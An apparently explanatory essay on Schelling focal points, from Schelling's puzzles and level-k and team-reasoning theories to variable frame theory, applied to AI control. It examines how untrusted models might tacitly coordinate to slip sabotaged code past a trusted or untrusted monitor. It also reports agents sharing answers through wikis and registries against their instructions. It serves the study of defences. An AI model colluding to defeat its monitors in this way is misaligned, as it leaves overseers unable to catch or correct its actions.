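# Focal points that only more capable AI models can find, and the risk for AI control

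## What is a focal point, and why might it matter for controlling AI?

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that players who cannot communicate tend to choose because each expects the others to see that it stands out. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Focal points matter for AI safety because developers now run many copies of a language model at once and use some models to check the work of others. Models that can find a focal point can act together without exchanging messages.

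Focal points are also called Schelling points, after the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City. Neither person had been told where to meet, and they had no prior understanding and no way to contact each other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time.

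The sample was small, unscientific by Schelling's own account, and local to New Haven, Connecticut. Schelling explained the answer in *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview with Steelman. Many respondents were students in New England, where most men and women attended separate colleges and met for dates in New York, and their trains all ran to Grand Central. Students who got the question in later decades "almost never give that response", Schelling said. Focal points therefore depend on the group and the time, and a different group may not share them.

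Schelling tried more abstract puzzles on the same kind of sample. In each, people won only if their answers matched.

| Puzzle | What people chose | Chance that two random choices match |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails | 1 in 2 |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three, with 7 just ahead of 100 | 1 in 6 |
| Check one of sixteen squares in a grid | 24 of 41 checked the upper left corner | 1 in 16 |
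| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 | Practically nil |
| Name an amount of money | 12 of 41 wrote $1,000,000 | Practically nil |

With the sixteen squares, two people drawn at random from that sample would both have checked the upper left corner about one time in three. That is more than five times as often as they would have picked the same square by choosing at random.

### Why game theory alone does not pick the answer

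*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the number puzzle. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of choices, 100 win. People often choose 1, 50 or 100.

This is a coordination game, because the players gain by making matching choices and there is more than one way to match. The standard tool for analysing such a game is the Nash equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines it as a prediction of every player's choice in which each choice is the best available, given the others' predicted choices. If each player expects the other to choose 37, neither can gain by choosing a different number, so "both choose 37" is an equilibrium. The same is true of all hundred possible matches.

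Myerson also explains why the number of equilibria matters. If a prediction is not an equilibrium, the players cannot all believe it, because at least one of them would want to depart from it. When a game has only one equilibrium, this argument determines what rational players will do. In the number game, it rules out the 9,900 mismatches but gives no reason to choose 1 over 37.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. In the number game, such a rule cannot favor one number over another, because every match has the same payoff. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that a player who ignores the options' names can only choose at random, with an equal chance for each option. With *n* options, this guarantees a 1 in *n* chance of a match, and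 no other strategy guarantees more.

The cost of ignoring labels is easy to work out. If one player chooses number *i* with probability pᵢ and the other with probability qᵢ, they match with probability

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₀₀q₁₀₀.

Two players who each pick at random from all hundred numbers match 1 time in 100. If both pick at random from 1, 50 and 100, they match 1 time in 3. If both always pick 1, they match every time. The rules and the prize are the same in all three cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the players treating some numbers as special.

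Predicting what the other player will do is not a simple solution, because the other player is predicting too. Schelling's example is a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband wants to go where his wife will go, and she will go wherever she thinks he expects her to. Theorists disagree about how people coordinate despite this circularity, but the puzzles in the table leave little doubt that they often do.

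### Trusted and untrusted models

AI control is the attempt to get useful work out of a model that may be untrustworthy. *AI Control*, by Redwood Research, the non-profit that introduced this line of work, defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Alignment research instead tries to give the model the right aims. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, compares control to a company's measures against sabotage by its own staff. The company limits access, keeps some information separate and watches what people do, without having to determine who is loyal.

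A developer might need such measures because a model with bad aims could behave well while it was being tested. How likely this is remains disputed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models showed more advanced planning and were better able to undermine oversight than a year earlier, but experts still disagreed widely about whether AI systems could escape human control. Without waiting for an answer, control researchers treat a capable model as untrusted whenever its developers cannot rule out that it is working against them.

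In a typical arrangement, the untrusted model writes computer code. Having people check all of it would take too long and cost too much, so a second model, the trusted monitor, reads the code first and flags the most suspicious pieces for people to examine. BlueDot reports that in early experiments by Redwood Research, with GPT-3.5 as the trusted model and GPT-4 as the untrusted one, this kind of monitoring kept deliberately sabotaged code out in 62% of test runs. Both models are now several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about present systems.

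The monitor is usually a weaker model because developers need good grounds to trust it, and those grounds are easier to find for a weak model. *Untrusted monitoring*, an explainer on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI so weak that people can certify its alignment directly. Redwood Research expects verification to become harder as models improve at strategic reasoning and at noticing when they are being evaluated. The strongest models therefore tend to be untrusted, which creates a capability gap between them and the monitor. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists as an open problem how to monitor smarter untrusted systems with a combination of people and "relatively trusted weaker systems". It adds that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing AIs either.

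The alternative, called untrusted monitoring, is to have a strong model do the checking, since it can follow what the other model is doing. In the same Redwood experiments, this method kept sabotaged code out in 79% of runs. But the monitor is itself untrusted and is usually another copy of the model it watches, so if one copy has bad aims, the other probably does too. *Untrusted monitoring* identifies collusion, in which the monitor deliberately reports bad actions as good, as the main way this method can fail.

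Any safeguard built from several models has some version of this weakness. Suppose each of two monitors misses a bad action one time in five. If their misses are independent, both will miss it only one time in twenty-five. But if both are colluding with the model they monitor, the second adds no protection.

Developers would catch a monitor that approved everything as soon as they tested it on work they knew to be bad. To collude undetected, the monitor would have to approve some bad work and reject the rest, and the model producing the work would have to anticipate which bad work it would approve. The two models would therefore be playing a coordination game. Developers can make collusion harder by cutting the channels through which models might pass messages, or by removing details from what the monitor sees. But if one choice stands out to both models as a focal point, they can coordinate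 without a message, even after developers close the channels.

AI agents have acted together against their developers' intentions. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2026, in which agents shared information about their tasks through an internal package registry and through a public wiki. These were not pure focal-point cases, because the agents exchanged explicit messages once they were there. But it is still unknown how so many of them arrived at the same wiki.

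### Three claims

The conjecture that links focal points to control is that more capable models will find meeting points that weaker ones cannot, and will use them to get past a weaker monitor. It contains three claims:

1. Coordination without communication improves with capability.
2. Strong models share focal points that weaker models cannot anticipate.
3. These shared points let strong models defeat a weaker monitor.

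It is tempting to run these together, as though evidence for better coordination were already evidence of danger. It isn't.

Suppose coordination improves with capability, so that two weak models playing the number game match half the time, while two strong ones match nearly always, and always on 1. A weak model that had to guess which number the strong pair would choose could still say 1 and be right. Better coordination on an obvious option makes the players easier to predict, so it doesn't make a monitor's job harder.

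Strong models can have focal points of their own only if something stands out to them that does not stand out to a weaker observer. Schelling touched on this possibility in passing. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain might go to its centre to find each other, but on an irregularly shaped plain only someone versed in mathematics would "naturally" expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity. Two mathematicians could find each other there while a searcher without mathematics looked somewhere else. Schelling reported no experiment on this, but the example is an early form of the idea that some focal points are ones only more capable people can see.

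The searcher may still succeed. Someone who cannot work out where the mathematicians will meet can follow one of them, or wait beside whatever they mean to steal. A monitor is often in a similar position. If it can recognise a flaw in code, it does not need to predict where two models will put the flaw or understand why they both chose that spot. A private focal point helps the strong models only where the monitor depends on predicting them, or where the work looks innocent to anyone who doesn't know what was special about it. The shared option must also be of some use to the models, since reliably agreeing on a number, for example, does no harm in itself.

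The links can also fail in the other direction. A strong model acting alone might get past a weak monitor simply because its work is too convoluted for the monitor to follow, so a experiment showing that monitoring gets worse as the capability gap widens is not by itself evidence about focal points. Strong models might also share a few focal points that weaker models miss without matching each other's choices more often overall than weaker models do.

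### Habit and deliberate coordination

Two models can give the same answer through shared habit or deliberate coordination. If you ask two copies of a model to name a city, both may give the same name out of habit, because it is the name the model usually gives, without either copy considering the other. In deliberate coordination, each model tries to match a partner by reasoning about what the partner will choose.

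Ballestero and colleagues call these "primary" and "strategic" algorithmic monoculture, and they separated the two by asking the same open-ended questions with and without a reason to match. When any answer would do, two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the task was to match, the figures rose to 72% and 31%. Much of the agreement between models therefore occurred even without a reason to match. For some questions, though, having to match greatly changed the models' answers. When asked for a positive number, they picked 1 about 6% of the time when any number would do, and 79% of the time when they had to match.

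Coordination through habit matters even though it involves no plan. Tan and colleagues gave copies of a model a quiz in which each copy lacked some of the answers, and a shared wiki where a copy could read a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt prohibited sharing answers and never mentioned that other copies were taking part. Copies of several models still passed answers to one another, because the copy that wrote a note and the copy that looked for one thought of the same page titles. Such habits are likely to be strongest when the monitor is a copy of the model it watches. They also leave little for an overseer to find in the models' written reasoning, because neither model has to think about a partner.

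Developers can, however, measure a habit in advance by putting the same question to a model many times and seeing which answers it favours. They can also use a different model as the monitor, since Tan and colleagues found that two models from different developers mostly chose different titles. Deliberate coordination is harder to measure this way. Models that reason about each other can abandon their usual answers, as they did with the number 1, and in principle they could also consider who is monitoring them and avoid the answers that monitor would expect.

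Reasoning about a partner is a skill, so it should improve as models become more capable. Agreement from habit depends on how alike two models are, and two weak copies can be as alike as two strong ones. If researchers record only how often models agree, they can't tell whether the models have become more similar or better at coordinating.

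## How do players settle on the same option without talking?

Theorists have offered three main explanations. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players start with what a naive player would choose and reason a few steps further. In team reasoning, each player looks for a rule that would serve both if both followed it. Symmetry accounts add that players can single out an option only if their shared description distinguishes it from the others.

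A small example shows how these differ. Two diners at separate tables each name an item from a list, and both win a prize if they name the same one. The items are chocolate cake, apple pie, ice cream and onion soup. Each diner gets the list in a different random order, so "the first item" is no help. Suppose that when nothing is at stake, 40% of people name the cake, 30% the ice cream, 20% the pie and 10% the soup. Two people who answer this way match with probability

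0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30,

which is only slightly better than the 1 in 4 they would get by choosing at random.

### Reasoning up from a naive choice

Cognitive hierarchy theory sorts players by how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player ignores the partner and names whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and says cake, because that gives the best chance of a match, 40%. A level-2 player expects a partner at a lower level, who is most likely to say cake, so the level-2 player says cake too, as does everyone at higher levels. Two diners at level 1 or higher therefore match every time, even though level-0 players have only a mild preference for cake.

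The theory has two versions. In a level-k model, each player believes that everyone else is exactly one level below. In a cognitive hierarchy model, each player believes that the others are spread across all the lower levels. Both versions give the same answer for the menu.

Some of the evidence on how many steps people take comes from hide-and-seek games, in which only one of the two players wants to match. Ariel Rubinstein and Amos Tversky had one player hide a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and let the other open one box. A hider who used each box equally often would lose the prize 25% of the time. But 37% of the hiders chose the third box, the A in the middle, and 46% of the seekers opened it. Seekers found the prize 32% of the time.

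*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Vincent Crawford, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Nagore Iriberri, describes a level-k model that reproduces this pattern. Naive (level-0) players favour the boxes that stand out, the B and the two ends. Level-1 hiders avoid those boxes and use the middle A, and level-2 seekers look for them there. The model's best fit put nobody at level 0, 19% of players at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. Researchers usually find levels about one lower than this, so most people seem to take only one or two steps of reasoning.

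Critics object that the modeller has to decide what a naive player would do, and that a flexible enough starting point can fit almost any result. To test this, Crawford and Iriberri applied the mixture of levels from the hide-and-seek games to a card game with an ace, a two, a three and a joker. They added only the assumption that naive players favour the ace and the joker, and the model then explained why players chose the joker unusually often in the early rounds. Other researchers, including Sugden, still argued that the starting point does not carry over well from one game to another, and Crawford answered them in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*. The dispute matters for focal points because the starting point almost entirely determines what players choose in a matching game, so if naive diners preferred pie, players at every higher level would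 choose pie too.

### Looking for a rule that serves both

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of team reasoning. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" instead of trying to predict their partner. The player considers rules that both could follow, works out how well the pair would do under each, and follows the best one.

| Rule, if both diners follow it | Chance of a match |
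|---|---|
| Name an item at random | 25% |
| Name your own favourite | 30% |
| Name the item you think most people prefer | 58%, if each diner has a 70% chance of thinking it is the cake and a 30% chance of thinking it is the ice cream |
| Name the only item that isn't a dessert | 100% |

A team reasoner therefore says soup, the least popular answer among naive players. A cognitive hierarchy that starts from those players' favourites would never reach soup, so experimenters can test the two theories against each other.

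Many economists are uneasy about team reasoning because it departs from the usual assumption that each player makes the best individual choice given what the other is likely to do. Saying "soup" is a good choice only if the partner will say it too, and the player's only reason to expect this is that the partner will reason the same way.

More conventional reasoning can lead to the same answer. Suppose a diner sees only two kinds of answer on the menu, "the soup" and "a dessert", and has no reason to think either more likely. The diner then expects the partner to say soup half the time and any particular dessert one time in six, so soup is the best reply. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games in which team reasoning and a best reply to random choice led to different predictions. The results did not fit the best reply to random choice. That removes one rival to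 team reasoning, but it leaves versions of cognitive hierarchy in which naive players have preferences, as they do in the menu example.

### What a shared description allows

Both theories assume that the diners can tell the items apart in the same way. Suppose instead that the menu is in a script neither can read, and that each has a shuffled copy. No rule could then pick out the same item for both, and extra intelligence would not help. Each diner could only choose at random, as Ballestero and colleagues proved for players who ignore the options' names.

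Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller developed this idea in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990). If players have no common language for the options, they must treat interchangeable options alike. Playing more than once can give them a language if they see each other's earlier choices. For example, if two diners choosing among three unreadable items fail to match on their first try, one item remains that neither named. Both can identify that item, so they can be sure of matching on the second try by choosing it.

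With two items, a failed first try leaves the diners only "the one I named" and "the one you named" to choose between. If both keep their own item or both switch, they miss again. They have to choose at random until they happen to match, and can then repeat that choice.

*Dynamic coordination with switching costs* (Ballard and Boosey, 2024) applies the same restriction to departments of an organisation that need compatible procedures but can't understand each other's techniques. Each change of procedure also has a cost in the model, so the departments can't simply keep switching until they match.

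*Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Christoph Kuzmics (2013), makes the role of the description explicit by defining a frame as the set of features a player uses to tell the options apart. If the frame does not distinguish two options, the player must be equally likely to choose either. A focal point is then a choice that meets this restriction and is singled out by some general norm, such as a preference for what serves everyone best.

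Suppose the menu has three desserts and two soups, and the diners can tell desserts from soups but can't distinguish the items within each group. They match one time in three if each picks a dessert at random and one time in two if each picks a soup, so they do best by choosing from the smaller group. A diner who could also tell the soups apart would gain nothing unless the partner could too. Bacharach's variable frame theory deals with cases like this, where players notice different features.

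### Four features that make an option stand out

A very detailed description creates the opposite problem, because it makes several items unique. On the original menu, the cake is the only item with chocolate, the pie is the only one with apples, and the ice cream is the only frozen one. If both diners followed the rule "name the only frozen item", they would match every time, but the same is true of "name the only item that isn't a dessert". Team reasoning alone doesn't determine which rule is better, so the players also need to share a sense of which is more obvious.

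Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000), in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions*, tried to make that sense precise enough for a computer program. They wanted automated agents to be able to coordinate when they could exchange few messages, because researchers at the time generally assumed that communication would take more of an agent's resources than computation. The paper's approach relied on four features.

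| Feature | When an option has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | It alone has some property | The only striped ball in a box of plain ones |
| Uniqueness complement | It alone lacks a property that all the others share | The onion soup, the only item that isn't a dessert |
| Centrality | It lies in the middle | The middle box in a row of five |
| Extremeness | It lies at the end of some order | The tallest building in a city |

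These features cover many familiar focal points. When people pick a number between 1 and 100, they often choose 1 or 100, which are the extremes, or 50, which is in the middle. But a list of features isn't enough for players to coordinate, because a player who favours extremeness and a partner who favours centrality will choose different numbers.

Aharon and colleagues state this condition mathematically. Each player gives every possible match a salience score, and the focal point is the match with the highest score. To be certain of choosing the same match, two players need to rank the matches in the same order and break ties the same way, but their scores can differ.

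### What people do when they have to match

People change their answers when they need to coordinate. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked two groups the same open-ended questions. The 88 people in one group could answer as they liked, while the 90 in the other had to match a partner they could not contact.

When asked for any day of the year, about 6% of people choosing freely named 25 December, compared with 44% of those trying to match. That date was already the most popular free choice, but on other questions people trying to match favoured a different answer. The most common free choice of number was 7, at 11%, but 40% of those trying to match wrote 1. The most common colour was blue among people choosing freely and red among those trying to match.

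If players started from what others would freely choose and made the best reply, they would pick 7, so the change from 7 to 1 is hard to explain this way. People may have looked for a better rule, such as "take the first number", or they may have wrongly thought that others would freely choose 1. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to find out what people expect.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) did this in *Explaining Focal Points* by adding a third task. They tested around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with a set of 14 multiple-choice questions for each site. In the pick task, people chose whatever they liked. In the guess task, they predicted what another person had picked. In the coordinate task, they tried to match a partner. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, answers in the coordinate task should follow the guesses. Team reasoners may instead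 agree on an option that few people pick and few expect others to pick, like the onion soup.

The researchers measured success with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *n* people answer and *m* of them choose a particular option, that option adds *m*(*m* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1) to the index. For example, if six of ten diners name the soup and four name the cake, the index is

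(6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 0.47.

Multiplying by the number of options gives the normalised coordination index, which is about 1 for random choice. For these ten diners and four menu items, it is 1.87.

The two sites gave conflicting results. The Amsterdam answers strongly supported team reasoning, and the Nottingham answers supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Aharon and colleagues, who put the same questions to language models, also used a model to sort the human answers by Kraus's four features. People in Amsterdam tended to use extremeness when picking and guessing. When they had to coordinate, they shifted towards using uniqueness complement and did better. People in Nottingham made little use of uniqueness complement but used the other three features.

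This sorting suggests one reason for the disagreement. When a list has an obvious odd one out, players who reason as a team can follow the rule of picking it, regardless of what they like. When there is no such option, the most popular answer may be the best available focal point, and both theories then predict that players will choose it. Bardsley and colleagues concluded more broadly, from their results and from questionnaires, that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. I would not read the results as a difference between Dutch and British people, since the questions differed as well as the participants.

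### When the players prefer different matches

So far, both players have earned the same amount for every match. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested what happens when the amounts differ. Students in a class each chose X or Y and won money only if they matched an anonymous partner. In the equal version, either match paid both players $5. In one unequal version, matching on X paid player 1 $5 and player 2 $6, and matching on Y reversed the amounts. Both players still earned much more by matching than by failing to match.

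van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated the games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. The table gives the chance that two randomly paired players would match in each study. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

| What the two players earn from a match | Crawford and colleagues | van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.1 | 38% | 49% |
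| 5 and 6 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 47% | 50% |

In the German experiment, the difference between 5 and 5.1 was worth four euro cents, but it reduced a nearly perfect match rate to the level of a coin toss. In the American experiment, the same small difference made players match less often than if they had tossed coins.

Level-k reasoning can explain how players do worse than chance. Suppose a naive player chooses the option that would pay them more if both players chose it, so a naive player 1 chooses Y and a naive player 2 chooses X. At level 1, each player expects the other to be naive and gives way, so player 1 chooses X, player 2 chooses Y, and they fail to match. At level 2, each expects the other to give way, so player 1 returns to Y and player 2 to X, and they fail again. Players match only if their levels differ by an odd number, so two players at the same level never match.

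A team reasoner would easily solve this game, because the rule "both choose X" still produces a match every time. Under that rule, player 1 earns only slightly less than in the better match in the 5 and 5.1 version, and even in the 5 and 10 version earns 5 instead of nothing. Most participants did not follow the rule.

The students' explanations show what they did instead. Van Elten and Penczynski put them into teams of two, and each team acted as one player. Each student wrote down a suggested choice and a message to persuade their teammate before seeing the teammate's view. A computer would later pick one teammate's final decision at random, so the students had a reason to explain themselves fully. One student justified an answer in the equal game with "X because it is in first place."

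In the equal X-Y game, nearly all of the strategic students' messages relied on the labels. In the unequal X-Y games, about one in ten or fewer did, and about three-quarters or more were based on the assumption that a naive player would choose the option with the higher payoff for themselves. The students also reasoned through more steps when the payoffs were unequal, and they coordinated less well. The unequal payoffs probably caused both.

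The messages need to be interpreted with some care, because research assistants had to judge each student's reasoning from a short note. The original two assistants agreed on only 60% of their initial classifications, and on 82% after each saw the other's judgments and could revise. Van Elten and Penczynski found just two messages in which a writer might have switched from asking what "they" would do to asking what "we" should do. Many students looked for a rule that both sides could follow, but the messages show little sign that they thought of the other side as part of their own team.

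In another game, Crawford and colleagues tested whether people would give up some money for a clear focal point. Players had to choose the same slice of a three-slice pie, in which one slice differed from the other two in colour and position. When all three slices paid 5, players matched 89% of the time. When the two similar slices paid 6 and the distinctive one still paid 5, the rate fell to 35%, about what random choice would give.

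The distinctive slice was still a good choice for a pair that could not tell the other two apart. If both players chose it, each would earn 5. If each chose at random between the two higher-paying slices, they would match half the time and earn 3 on average. People were nonetheless drawn to the higher payoffs. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found a similar pattern in other games with three possible matches. Players were more likely to find the best joint solution when it divided the payoffs more equally than the alternatives did, and less likely when both would have earned more from one of the other matches.

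### Would more able players coordinate better?

In cognitive hierarchy theory, the first step of reasoning about the partner helps a lot, but further steps add little. In the menu example, moving from level 0 to level 1 raises the chance of a match from 30% to 100%, so level 2 cannot improve on it. Extra steps also cannot resolve a disagreement about where to start. If one diner believes that most people name the cake and the other believes that most name the ice cream, they will keep giving those different answers at every level. In the unequal X-Y game, two level-5 players fail to match as often as two level-1 players.

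An able player could still do better by knowing more accurately what a naive person would say, especially when two answers are almost equally popular. In the cognitive hierarchy version of the theory, though not in the level-k version, a player at a higher level also has a more accurate picture of the mixture of partners. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* gives an example from American telecommunications, where more experienced or better educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors, and their firms survived more often. But those managers gained by avoiding one another, so their success shows that ability can help people predict each other, but gives less reason to think that it helps them choose the same option.

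Ability can matter more in team reasoning, because a player has to notice the best rule before following it. For example, two players might each see the numbers 15, 21, 33, 37, 39 and 51 in a different order. A player who knows some arithmetic may notice that 37 is the only prime number. Two players who notice this could both choose 37, while a player who doesn't might choose 15 because it is the smallest.

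Seeing more patterns can also make the choice harder. Able players will notice the smallest number, the largest and the prime. Any of these would work if both players chose it, but they need to agree on which is most obvious. If they know that 15, the smallest, will work, they have no reason to switch to 37, the prime. A player with a less able partner has a reason to avoid the prime, because the partner may not notice it. Team reasoning therefore predicts that able pairs will do better mainly where the simple rules fail or conflict.

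According to symmetry accounts, if two options look exactly alike in the players' shared description, no amount of reasoning lets both players pick the same one with certainty. Greater ability helps only if it gives both players the same new way to tell the options apart.

Researchers have less direct evidence on ability than on the theories themselves. Aharon and colleagues cite work by Laufer and colleagues (2022) suggesting that people coordinate better when they can reason more about the task and the possible strategies. That fits team reasoning, but also cognitive hierarchy theory if the extra thought moves people from level 0 to level 1. To distinguish the two theories, an experiment would need options like the onion soup or the prime number, where the answer that serves both players differs from the one most people would naively choose.

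## Can two players share a focal point that an observer misses?

Two players can share a focal point that an observer misses if both notice a feature that the observer does not. To coordinate on it, each must also expect the other to notice it, and they have little reason to use it if an obvious option would work just as well. Even if they do use it, an observer who knows how often they choose each option can predict their choices at least as often as the players match.

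### Players can choose only what they can describe

Bacharach introduced variable frame theory in 1993. In this theory, a player's frame is the set of features the player uses to tell the options apart. Players can have different frames and may not know each other's.

*Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) illustrates the theory with wine bottles. Suppose there are ten bottles, identical except that one is shaped like a hock bottle and nine like claret bottles. Two players win if they choose the same bottle. A player who notices the shapes can choose the hock bottle, choose a claret bottle at random, or choose at random from all ten. A player who doesn't notice them can only choose at random from all ten. The table gives the chance of a match for each pair of choices.

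| | Partner takes the hock bottle | Partner takes a random claret bottle | Partner takes any bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the hock bottle | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Take a random claret bottle | 0% | 11% | 10% |
| Take any bottle | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Two players who both notice the shapes do best by choosing the hock bottle. A player who notices them risks nothing by choosing it in this game, because a partner who misses the shapes will match any choice 10% of the time.

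In this theory, noticing a feature means thinking of it while choosing. Most people could tell the nine claret bottles apart by small flaws in the glass if asked, but few would think of doing so. An observer can therefore fail to notice a feature that it is able to see.

The theory also implies that players can reason about partners who notice fewer features than they do, but not about features they themselves miss. Someone who notices both the shape and the colour of some objects can work out what a partner who notices only the colour would choose. Someone who notices only the colour cannot do the reverse, because wondering whether the partner is thinking about shape already requires thinking about shape. So the players may be able to predict what an observer expects of them, while the observer cannot consider the feature they are using.

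This restriction applies only to the particular feature. An observer who watches two strangers repeatedly pick the same bottle out of ten can infer that something sets it apart, without knowing what.

Noticing a feature does not always produce a focal point, either. If all ten bottles had different colours, a player who noticed the colours could identify any bottle, but none would stand out by colour because every colour would be unique. Bacharach's theory handles this with a rule that players must treat groups of equal size alike. Colour divides the bottles into ten groups of one, so it favours none of them, but the hock bottle is still the best choice because shape divides them into a group of one and a group of nine.

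### Rare features against obvious ones

The choice is harder when the rarest option is also the one a partner is most likely to overlook. *Focal Points* (Janssen, 1998) explains this with an example of Bacharach's. Two players each choose one of ten wooden blocks and win a prize if they choose the same one. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red. One red block has a wavy grain, and the other nine blocks have a straight grain. Everyone notices the colours, but each player notices the grain only with probability v.

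A player who notices only the colours should pick a yellow block, since there are just two of them. If both players do this, they match half the time. A player who notices the grain could instead choose the wavy block, which is unique, but will match only if the partner has noticed it too. If everyone who notices the wavy block chooses it, this player matches with probability v, so the wavy block is the better choice when v is above 1/2. At v = 0.7, for example, it gives a 70% chance of a match instead of 50%.

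In general, players weigh how small a group is against how likely their partner is to notice it. If three blocks had a wavy grain and 90% of people noticed it, a player who chose one of those three would match at most 30% of the time, so choosing a yellow block would be better.

In *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) tested variable frame theory on people playing coordination games. The results confirmed most of the theory's claims for these games, including the trade-off between the size of a group and the chance that a player's partner notices the group.

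A test like this has to measure what people notice separately from what they choose. Otherwise, as Janssen points out, the theory can explain almost any choice after the fact. If somebody picks yellow, one can claim that they missed the grain or doubted that their partner would see it. Bacharach and Bernasconi estimated what their subjects noticed from earlier experiments with the same people and from the subjects' written reports. The theory did quite well with those estimates, though this tested the theory and their measure of noticing together.

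They also found evidence of what Bacharach and Stahl call noticer bias. People who have thought of a feature tend to overestimate how many others will think of it. With the wooden blocks, this could lead players to choose a worse option. If 40% of people notice the grain, but those people believe that 60% do, they will choose the wavy block and match 40% of the time, when they could have matched 50% of the time by choosing yellow.

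The experiment does not show that more capable people notice more. Bacharach and Bernasconi assumed that the chance of thinking of a feature did not depend on a player's skill or experience, as Charness and Sontuoso (2023) note in *The Doors of Perception*. Variable frame theory explains how a difference in what players notice could give some of them a private focal point, but it does not address whether greater capability produces such a difference.

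### When is a subtle feature worth using?

A small illustrative model, with numbers that do not come from any experiment, shows when players would use a subtle feature. Suppose there are k obvious options, which everyone sees and nobody can rank. A subtle feature marks one further option, and each player independently notices it with probability v. Players who miss it choose at random among the obvious options. The wooden blocks are the case where k = 2.

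Suppose first that everyone who notices the subtle option chooses it. A player who does so matches with probability v. If that player switched to an obvious option, a match would require a partner who had missed the subtle one and happened to pick the same obvious one, which has probability (1 − v)/k. The player has no reason to switch if

v ≥ (1 − v)/k, which is the same as v ≥ 1/(k + 1).

The subtle option is then stable, but it may be a poor choice. If everyone ignored it, the players would match with probability 1/k. For a player who notices it, using it is better only if v is greater than 1/k.

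Players who miss the subtle option do worse when others use it, because they never match a partner who has noticed it. Across all pairs, the chance of a match is v² + (1 − v)²/k, where the first term covers pairs who both notice the option and the second covers pairs who both miss it. This exceeds 1/k only if v is greater than 2/(k + 1).

| Number of obvious options (k) | Stable if v is at least | Better for players who notice it if v is above | Better on average for all pairs if v is above |
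|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Never | Never |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 11% | 20% |

With the wooden blocks and v = 0.6, players who notice the grain raise their chance of a match from 50% to 60% by choosing the wavy block. This lowers the chance for players who miss the grain from 50% to 20%, and the average for all pairs from 50% to 44%. Players can therefore make coordination worse overall by acting sensibly on what they notice.

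Charness and Sontuoso found a similar effect in an experiment with 108 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each of ten games, two partners saw the same three coloured shapes in a column and earned $1.25 each if they chose the same one. Before choosing, one partner answered three extra questions about how likely other people were to notice the colours, the shapes and the order. The questions made this partner think about all three features without favouring any of them.

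Charness and Sontuoso calculated from people's choices that two people who hadn't answered the extra questions would match 50.2% of the time. If one partner had answered them, the rate was 44.6%, and it was lower than the rate for the other pairs in all six sessions. People who had answered the questions chose the top shape 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the others, probably because the questions had made them think about the order. Since only one partner in each pair got the questions, the experiment measured how much noticing more than one's partner reduces matching. Two partners who both noticed more might have matched more often.

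The answers also showed that people disagree about what others notice. On average, they put the chance that others had noticed the colours at 87%, the shapes at 83% and the order at 71%, but individual estimates varied widely and changed from game to game. Bacharach's theory assumes that everyone who notices a feature has the same, correct estimate of how many others do. If their estimates differ, two players who have both noticed the subtle option may still fail to match, because one thinks it is safe to use and the other doesn't.

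Charness and Sontuoso also describe an experiment by Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy that is more directly about ability. Blume and Gneezy assumed that only more able players would notice a pattern in the options that offered the best way to match. People chose differently when matching an unknown partner than when matching their own earlier choice. This suggests that the more able players allowed for partners who might miss the pattern, as the theory would predict.

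The case of a single obvious option (k = 1) matters most for the conjecture about capable models. If everyone can see that option, two players can match every time by choosing it, and a subtle option can never do better. The players need a reason to avoid the obvious option before they would use the subtle one, such as a third party who would stop them if it could predict their choice.

### Adding an observer

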